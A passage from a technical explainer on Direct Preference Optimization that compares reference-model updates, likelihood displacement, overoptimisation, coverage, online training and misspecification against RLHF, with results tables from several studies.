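The drawback of hard updates is that training no longer has a fixed optimum. Suppose each stage between updates reaches its optimum and the labels keep the same split. Each stage then adds the reward gap divided by β to the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so k stages have the same effect as one stage with β divided by k. In the earlier example, with β at 1 and a 65% preference, each stage adds 0.62 nats. Ten stages make the two responses equally likely. Ten more make the better one 500 times as likely as the other, and nothing in the loss stops the process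 after the first ten.

Soft updates go further in this direction. With α at 0.6, the reference model trails the policy by only a step or two, so the weight factor should stay near 0.5 on every pair. The learning rate and the length of training are then the main limits on drift.

Gorbatovski and colleagues answer that drift is harmless if quality doesn't decline. They compared models at equal KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 rated those trained with a moving reference higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. This supports their answer for those qualities. But if the policy loses an ability between updates, the next reference model will lack it too and so can't restore it.

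What the policy learns between updates also matters. Kim and colleagues split the preference data into an easier and a harder part and ran DPO on the easier part first, then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference for the second stage. Their method, stepwise DPO (sDPO), averaged 74.31 on four benchmarks, against 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. But when they split the data at random, the average was 72.56. They updated the reference model in that run too, so the gain seems to have come from training on the easier data first.

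Mistakes can also build up over repeated updates. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, with new pairs in each round and the previous policy as the reference. They also tried a reference that merged the parameters of all the models so far, with mixing weights learned from the preference data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred each model's responses to those of the fine-tuned starting model.

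| Labels flipped at random | Reference in rounds 2 and 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Previous policy | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| None | Merged models | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Previous policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Merged models | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Previous policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Merged models | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

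With clean labels, using the previous policy as the reference worked in every round. With 10% of labels flipped, the third round made the model worse. Fu and Xue explain that a policy trained on wrong labels passes on its errors when it becomes the next reference. Merging prevented the decline, probably because the earlier models still limit how far the reference moves. It also helped with clean labels, so resistance to noise can't be the only reason it works. A simple average of the models reached only 63.7% in the third round at 10% noise, so the learned weights mattered too.

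Updating the reference model means engineers can no longer compute its log-probabilities once and store them. It also makes implicit rewards from different stages hard to compare, because each stage uses a different reference. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, which describes DPO on one preference objective after another, keeps stages comparable by updating the reference model for training but measuring every stage against the original one.

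### Why the results point both ways

The table compares scores on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, from two teams that tested the same four models.

| Method | Tested by | Mistral 7B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Meng and colleagues | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| ORPO | Meng and colleagues | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
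| DPO | Yuan and colleagues | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO | Yuan and colleagues | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| TR-DPO | Yuan and colleagues | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| HyPO, full version | Yuan and colleagues | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

SimPO beats DPO on every model within each team's results, but the second team's DPO beats the first team's SimPO on three of the four models. Differences in tuning and set-up are therefore about as large as the difference between having a reference model and not having one. Liu and colleagues saw such differences reverse a ranking when ORPO, which scored 14.7 and had beaten Zephyr, a model trained using DPO with β at 0.1, lost to DPO with β at 0.01.

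The alternatives also change more than the reference model. SimPO adds length normalisation and a target margin, sDPO adds an easy-to-hard order, and the full version of HyPO adds a reference model trained with SimPO. Of the experiments here, the one-line clip and TR-DPO come closest to changing only the reference. Both beat a frozen reference, which is reasonable evidence that DPO often holds a model too close to a mediocre starting point. It still makes sense to tune β first, since that requires no design changes and recovers some of the same gain.

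When the label for a pair conflicts with the reference model, DPO produces a compromise between the two, and almost every remedy shifts that compromise towards the label. This helps on a benchmark if the labels are good by the benchmark's standard. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval 2, so a model that follows the labels more closely has an advantage on that test. Gorbatovski and colleagues found gains on two datasets with human labels, the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries, but GPT-4 again judged which responses were better.

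## What goes wrong when the pairs never change?

DPO still trains on the same stored pairs if the reference model is changed or removed. For each prompt, the loss compares two responses and depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. In the first worked example, the chosen response gained 5 nats and the rejected one lost 5, which reduced the loss to 0.313 with β at 0.1. The loss is also 0.313 if the chosen response loses 10 nats and the rejected one loses 20, although the chosen response is then about 22,000 times less likely than before training.

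The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the stored responses lose must go to others, and the pair contains no information about which ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with three possible responses, where the data contains one label for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss, whether it splits all its probability between them or almost always gives C, which nobody has judged.

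*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination. A fine-tuned model gives both stored responses far more probability than it gives to gibberish, so forgetting tends to lower both. Once the margin between them is wide, the weight factor is close to zero and almost nothing in the loss raises them again.

An update that lowers the probability of one long response also changes the probabilities of thousands of similar responses, because they all depend on the same network parameters. These wider changes are the problem, since any single long response is already so improbable that lowering its probability hardly matters.

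### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

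| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Gained probability despite a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None; other spellings of "yes" gained |

The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary and computes another vector from the text so far. A token's score is the inner product of the two, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. This also raises the score of every other token whose vector has a positive component in that direction.

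Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, roughly negativity and emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). A step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +2. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as intended. But if the three tokens started with probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" falls to 13% and "Yes" rises to 86%. This happens because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the subtraction removes the shared part and leaves a direction that points away from both.

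Longer responses add a similar effect through the vectors that the model computes at each token. Let S₊ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and S₋ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_+, S_-\rangle - \|S_+\|^2$$

A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. Researchers tested this by training separate models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the ranking by CHES score. Ranking the sets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. On the lowest-scoring pairs, the chosen responses gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

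Probability can also move after the two responses diverge. An update then lowers the probability of the rejected response's next token in a context where the chosen response has no token to raise. The lost probability goes mostly to whichever token was already the most likely. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in Pythia-410M trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where chosen and rejected responses both lost probability to outputs the model was already confident about.

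### Training on refusals can reduce refusals

Displacement matters most where the neighbouring responses are dangerous. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred over compliance, and a reward model broke ties. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

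For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs are similar to "No" against "Never", and DPO moved probability away from refusals in general. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with two compliant answers.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but above that the refusal rate dropped again. This means discarding at least 85% of the pairs, which supports the developers' practice of discarding near-ties, at least for plain DPO.

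The models in this experiment had written the responses themselves, so drawing the pairs from the starting model isn't enough to prevent displacement. But the experiment used small models and one narrow goal. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO usually improves results. Displacement is riskier in mathematics, because few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

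### Whose responses are in the pairs?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related patterns: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses to unseen responses. They argue from the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability. This gradient is larger for the rejected response than for the chosen one by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected probability. If the chosen response has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the rejected response's gradient is 100 times larger, and the ratio grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

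This argument depends on which variable the gradients are taken with respect to. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues also argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients are balanced, but DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are balanced in the same way.

The paper's experiments are more useful than its derivation. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to responses that appeared in no pair. The effect was mildest when the network was initially fairly likely to give both responses in a pair. This imitates training on data from the model itself (on-policy) rather than from another source (off-policy).

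The team then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight solutions from the model being trained. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's own solutions as the chosen responses and solutions from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the rejected ones. The table shows the share of test solutions that got full marks from GPT-4.

| Source of chosen response | Source of rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
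|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| The model | The model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | The model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| The model | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs gave the best results for both models. With the 13B model, using Qwen's responses as the rejected ones gave worse results than no DPO. The result for the 33B model is less clear, since fully off-policy pairs produced about two thirds of the on-policy gain. The sources of the responses also differ in style and quality, so the model could widen the margins by learning to tell the sources apart, without improving at mathematics.

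### Lower loss, worse responses

In RLHF, overoptimisation means that the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a third offline loss called SLiC, with seven values of β for each. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell.

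With looser penalties, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data. The later decline was worst for the smallest model. IPO moved less far from the reference for a given β and was less prone to the decline, which is consistent with the argument for a finite target margin. The decline remained after correcting for length, so long responses can't fully explain it.

During training, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit rewards were only weakly related to the win rate, so a developer has to generate responses and compare them to detect the decline.

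The study also defends falling probabilities. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. If it has learned to imitate them well, they are roughly samples from it, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative after any change, so the policy can't learn anything unless the chosen responses lose probability on average. In the experiments, win rates improved at first while these probabilities fell, and declined only later. A fall in the chosen response's probability therefore does not reliably show by itself that training is going wrong.

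### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the difference between offline and online training through coverage, meaning how well the data represents the responses that a policy may come to produce. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model. Global coverage then requires one constant C that satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C$$

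for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could produce. If the reference model gives some response a probability of one in a million, and a policy could learn to give it every time, C is at least a million.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of C times the typical error of its implicit rewards on the data, where C bounds the coverage ratio for every policy. Without this global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, which can make C much smaller.

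The proof uses three responses. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 50% each to A and B and zero to C, and that A and B have the same reward. The best policy is the reference model. If DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, A and B each keep e^−0.1, or 90.5%, of their proper probability, and C gets the remaining 9.5%. If the error is 0.1, C gets 63%. The DPO loss is the same in every case because the errors for A and B cancel.

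RLHF would penalize this change, because its KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses and rises as soon as the policy starts to produce C. DPO's derivation starts from the same penalty, but its final loss includes only stored responses.

The theorem shows that bad policies can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. A real language model also gives every response some probability, so the ratio is finite, though often enormous. RLHF's guarantee is looser than it sounds, because it only keeps the divergence below 2R/β, assuming the reward model's outputs stay between −R and R. With rewards between −5 and 5 and β at 0.1, that allows 100 nats.

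Song and colleagues tested a remedy called HyPO, which is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. It keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate rose from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5% under HyPO, while divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.4 to 30.7.

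### When moving past the data helps

When training lowers the probability of both responses in a stored pair, the lost probability can also go to a better response. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose vectors lie on a line: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference model gives each a third of the probability, and the data compares only the first two. If the label favours the second, training moves along the difference between their vectors, (−½, ½), which also raises the probability of the third. Once the second response's log-probability has risen by 1 nat relative to the first's, the three probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The chosen response has fallen from 33% to 24%, which is the right outcome if the third response is better still.

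As with "Never", "No" and "Yes", training extrapolates along the line from the rejected response through the chosen one and beyond. The pair doesn't record whether a new response beyond the chosen one is better or worse, but a label on that response would show which.

### Why on-policy sampling needs fewer labels

Suppose a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time and a worse one otherwise. If it samples two responses per prompt, only about 2% of the pairs compare the excellent response with a worse one. Once training has raised the excellent response's probability to 50%, half of the newly sampled pairs make that comparison. New pairs therefore become more informative as the policy improves, but in a fixed dataset sampled from the starting model, the share stays at about 2%.

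*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO can need fewer labels when it runs in rounds, with each new batch of pairs sampled from the latest policy. The number of labels it needs to reach an error of ε is then proportional to ln(1/ε). For any method that samples only from the starting model, the worst case is proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. Both are multiplied by a coverage constant, so the first batch still has to be large if the starting model rarely produces good responses.

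The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that rewards are linear in known features, and that the policy can represent the optimum. It does not cover a judge with systematic errors. Kim and colleagues also show that mixing on-policy samples with a carefully designed set of comparisons, prepared before training, can reach the target in two rounds, so some of the benefit comes from choosing the comparisons well.

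### Holding up the chosen response

Other fixes keep the stored pairs and change the loss. Two of them share the abbreviation DPOP. The older, DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024), adds a penalty whenever the policy gives the chosen response less probability than the reference model does. In the example at the start of this section, the penalty would apply to a chosen response that loses 10 nats but not to one that gains 5.

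A more common alternative adds a supervised fine-tuning term that trains the model to also imitate the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the loss of refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates further.

These methods set a floor on the chosen response's probability but don't control where the probability taken from the rejected response goes. They also assume that the chosen response should stay likely, which is doubtful when both responses are bad. In Song and colleagues' example, the chosen response's probability should fall from 33% to 24%, and the floor would hold back this useful extrapolation.

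*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses a softer version called SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model for any chosen response that has lost probability. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

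Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a term that DPO computes incompletely. They prove that, with unlimited data, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

Here s(y) is the response's Borda count minus a half, and the KL divergence compares a fair coin with the policy's implied preference probability. The first term favours responses that win more than half of their comparisons. The second is a regulariser that pulls all implicit rewards together. Because it needs no labels, it could cover every possible response, but ordinary DPO evaluates it only on the labelled pairs, where shifting both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

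Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) restores the rest of the regulariser. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so PRO treats all the unlabelled ones as a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This adds almost no computation. If the regulariser is strong enough for an optimum to exist, then at that optimum the ratio of policy to reference probability is higher for well-liked responses than for the hyper response, and lower for disliked ones. The probabilities of liked and disliked responses therefore can't both fall below their reference values.

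In Guo and colleagues' experiments, PRO matched or beat DPO. When they trained PRO on single responses marked good or bad, it did about as well with one good response per hundred bad ones as with equal numbers of each.

PRO fixes the total probability of the unlabelled responses but not how it is divided among them. Guo and colleagues consider this minor because most of those responses start out extremely unlikely. But when responses are long, the hyper response contains nearly all the probability, including that of every unlabelled refusal and every unlabelled harmful answer. PRO should keep a refusal in the stored pairs from becoming less likely, but its regulariser does not prevent probability from moving from other refusals to harmful answers.

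### Penalising the reference model's own answer

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) introduces the newer DPOP. Before training, the reference model generates one response to each prompt by taking the most likely token at every step. During training, the loss penalises this greedy response whenever the policy still ranks the stored pair in the wrong order, and the penalty grows with the size of the mistake. Sun reasons that the greedy response shows what the policy would probably produce without correction.

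On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the method scored 46.4 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 41.8 for DPO and 44.0 for SimPO. With Gemma 2 9B, it scored 78.2, compared with 66.9 for DPO and 73.1 for SimPO. Sun chose the settings by their scores on the same benchmark, which probably inflates the method's results. Another form of the penalty did slightly worse than plain DPO.

The method's weak point is that nobody judges the greedy response. The reference model's own answer can be better than both answers in a stored pair, yet if the policy misranks that pair, the method suppresses it. Sun acknowledges that future work must separate harmful greedy responses from acceptable ones, and that tests of reasoning, factual accuracy and safety are still missing.

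*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gives a reason to expect little from new losses in general. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on school maths problems using DPO and 19 variants, including a 2024 method called DPOP, presumably Pal's. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO, which includes an imitation term, came closest, with 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%. But with five runs per method, the test could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

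### Fresh pairs during training

The direct remedy is to generate new responses from the policy during training and have a person or an automated judge label them. Online DPO does this at every update, and iterative DPO does it in larger rounds. If probability has moved to a bad response, the policy will start to produce it, and it can then appear in a new pair as the rejected response.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often they copied the latest policy into the model that generates responses: after every update, after every few updates or never. For mathematics, a program labelled the responses by checking their final answers. For chat, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that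 compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt.

| Method | Generator updated | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Not applicable | 47.4% | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1 |
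| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2 |

Fresh pairs helped a great deal on both tasks, and DPO with fresh pairs did about as well as reinforcement learning. On mathematics, pairs from a generator up to 100 updates old worked as well as pairs from the current one. Some runs also updated the reference model, so fresh pairs may not explain the whole gain.

Adding an imitation term to online DPO did not improve results on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that the chosen responses lost hardly any probability in these runs, which suggests that fresh pairs had already solved the problem the term is meant to address.

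Li's comparison also favours the online method, but it is weaker evidence about DPO because that method was a version of GRPO. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the online method solved 58.0% of the school maths problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO. Plain imitation of correct solutions reached 54.4% without any fresh data. On harder competition problems, all the methods Li compared scored within about half a percentage point of each other.

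Fresh pairs don't always help. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained two multilingual models on pairs of responses that the models had generated before training. A reward model chose the pairs from 64 responses per prompt. These pairs worked better than off-policy ones, but generating new pairs during training brought no further improvement. This may differ from Lanchantin and colleagues' result because a large, well-chosen batch from the starting model can already provide much of the benefit when training changes the model only slightly.

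### What fresh pairs cost

Unlike standard DPO, online DPO has to generate text during training. Guo and colleagues estimate that generating text is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training on it. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 processors for training and another 8 to generate responses. Zhang and colleagues needed 1.28 million responses per language for 20,000 prompts in a single round.

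Every new pair also needs a judgement, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that frequent calls to a human or automatic judge can add significantly to the cost. As a compromise, it generates one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixes them with existing data. Updating the generator only occasionally also saves time, because many processors can then generate responses in parallel while training continues.

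The judge in these experiments is a program or another model, because people can't label pairs fast enough to keep up with training. Fresh labels average out the judge's random mistakes, but not its biases. The policy learns to produce more of the responses the judge overrates, and the judge marks them as chosen again. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, the reward model favoured long responses, so responses kept getting longer. The team compensated by dividing the reward by length when it selected the final model.

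A weak judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small model to label pairs for a larger one, Qwen2.5-3B. Offline training consistently worked better than online training, because the policy's new responses looked less and less like the data the small model had learned to judge from, whereas it could label the old pairs well.

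Training on fresh pairs from one kind of task can make a model worse at another. Lanchantin and colleagues' model solved 47.4% of the MATH500 problems before training, but only 35.0% after online DPO on chat prompts alone. With training on chat and mathematics together, it solved 57.3%, but this relied on a program that could check the answers.

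## Are these faults of DPO or of preference data in general?

A developer can test whether a fault comes from DPO by running RLHF on the same preference pairs. If the fault remains, the developer needs better data or a different objective rather than a different algorithm.

Many of these faults also affect RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DPO inherits the assumptions of a scalar reward and Bradley-Terry choices. RLHF's reward model also learns only from the labels, so it can't recover the weights behind a conflict pair or distinguish two opposed camps from an indifferent population.

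| Fault | Does RLHF share it? |
|---|---|
| Labels hide how people weighed one value against another | Yes |
| Different kinds of disagreement produce identical labels | Yes |
| Rewards follow Borda count instead of average benefit | Yes |
| The policy exaggerates majority preferences | Yes, because the objective is the same |
| A pair with one label calls for an infinite reward gap | In theory, but reward models tend to underfit |
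| The reference model holds down good responses that it rarely gives | Yes, through the KL penalty |
| Learning slows before the policy ranks a pair correctly | No |
| Probability moves to responses that nobody has judged | Less, because RLHF scores and penalises the policy's own responses |
| The result depends on how often labellers compared each pair, even with unlimited data | Not if the reward model can represent the true reward |

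RLHF has its own weakness. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ultra-DPO* that DPO learns from human labels on old responses, while RLHF learns from a reward model's predictions about new ones, which become less reliable as the policy changes.

The reference model's place in the table is open to dispute. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference margin is greater than minus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference margin is −5, the reward gap is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the optimal margin for RLHF is −5 + 2 = −3, which still favours the worse response. Yang and colleagues say that DPO has a different objective in such cases, because it rewards any improvement over the reference model. But a gap of 0.2 means that 55% of people prefer the better response, and with enough labels in that proportion the DPO loss is also lowest at −3. The two methods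 differ here only if every label is treated as certain, and a reward model fitted to such labels would also have an infinite gap. When the condition fails, therefore, both methods favour the worse response.

### When the policy can't represent the reward

In principle, a reward model adds no information beyond the labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, however few pairs there are, if three conditions hold: training finds the exact optimum, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and the policy can represent the best solution.

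Gopalan and colleagues study what happens to DPO when the policy can't represent the reward that produced the labels, which statisticians call misspecification. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss on a pair is the cross-entropy between people's true choice probabilities and the ones that the policy implies. Cross-entropy equals a KL divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the loss gives

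$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\hat r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, r is the true reward, and n is the number of times labellers compared the pair. DPO therefore projects r onto 𝓡, meaning it finds the reward in 𝓡 closest to r. If 𝓡 contains r, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the counts determine which pairs DPO fits best.

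Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1. The reference model has t = 0, so each response starts with probability one third. Relative to C, the implicit reward of A is βt and that of B is −βt, so whenever A gains on C, B loses the same amount. No value of t fits the true rewards, in which A beats C by 1 and B beats C by 2.

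Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting βt to 1. That pushes B, the best response, below C. The table shows the calculation for β = 10.

| Policy | t | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.000 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against C | 0.100 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.968 |
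| DPO, each pair equally common | −0.043 | 31.9% | 34.8% | 33.3% | 2.015 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A against B | −0.050 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.017 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.053 | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 2.018 |

With the wrong mix of comparisons, DPO lowers the average reward and ranks A above B, even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This happens even though the reference model covers every response well. It gives each one a probability of one third, so no policy can make any of them more than three times as likely. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the global coverage condition proposed by Song and colleagues doesn't guarantee a good policy when the policy is misspecified.

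DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction only when comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data, assuming the other two pairs are equally common. Sampling both responses from the reference model would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then improve the policy. But many real datasets contain responses from other models or pairs that developers have filtered, so their pair frequencies can be far from those that sampling from the reference model would produce.

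### Why RLHF avoids the reversal

In this analysis, RLHF first trains a separate reward model that can represent the rewards 2, 3 and 1. With unlimited data, the model can learn these rewards even if only a small share of comparisons involve B. The reinforcement learning stage then averages the rewards over the responses the policy generates, so it no longer matters how often labellers compared each pair.

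RLHF also can't reduce the average reward here. The reference model has no KL penalty, so its score on the objective is just its average reward. The optimal policy must score at least as high after subtracting its own penalty, so its average reward can't be lower. This argument requires an accurate reward model. If the data contained no comparisons with B, the labels would give the reward model no information about B.

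Gopalan and colleagues' general theory assumes a large β because it treats implicit rewards as a linear function of the parameters, which is accurate only if the policy stays very close to the reference model. Developers usually set β far lower, so the policy can move much further. In the toy example, the relationship between t and the implicit reward gaps happens to be exactly linear, so the reversal persists at small β. With β at 0.1 and almost all comparisons between A and C, DPO gives A nearly every time, for an average reward of about 2, while RLHF gives B nearly every time, for about 3. The theory doesn't show how often such reversals occur in real networks with a small β.

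It's also unclear how misspecified a large language model is. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan argued that a reward function has to score every possible response to every possible prompt, and that even a model with billions of parameters can't vary all those scores independently. That's true, but the projection covers only the stored pairs. A model that large may fit tens of thousands of pairs almost perfectly, in which case it doesn't have to fit some pairs worse to fit others better. Yang and colleagues likewise expect the approximation error to be small for networks with more parameters than they need.

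### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every stored response. These numbers let the loss fit parts of the reward that the policy can't express. Without a restriction they could explain all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only adjustments that wouldn't change the policy RLHF would choose. To a close approximation when β is large, they must satisfy

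$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=0$$

with the gradient taken at the reference model. In the toy example, this means that A and B must have the same δ. Setting βt to −0.5 and making the δ of A and B 1.5 higher than that of C then gives A a lead of 1 over C and B a lead of 2, which matches the true rewards. All three comparisons fit exactly, so their frequencies stop mattering. With β at 10, t is −0.05, close to the optimum for RLHF.

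For large models, the team replaces the strict condition with a penalty computed on each batch. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6% and AuxDPO scored 52.0%.

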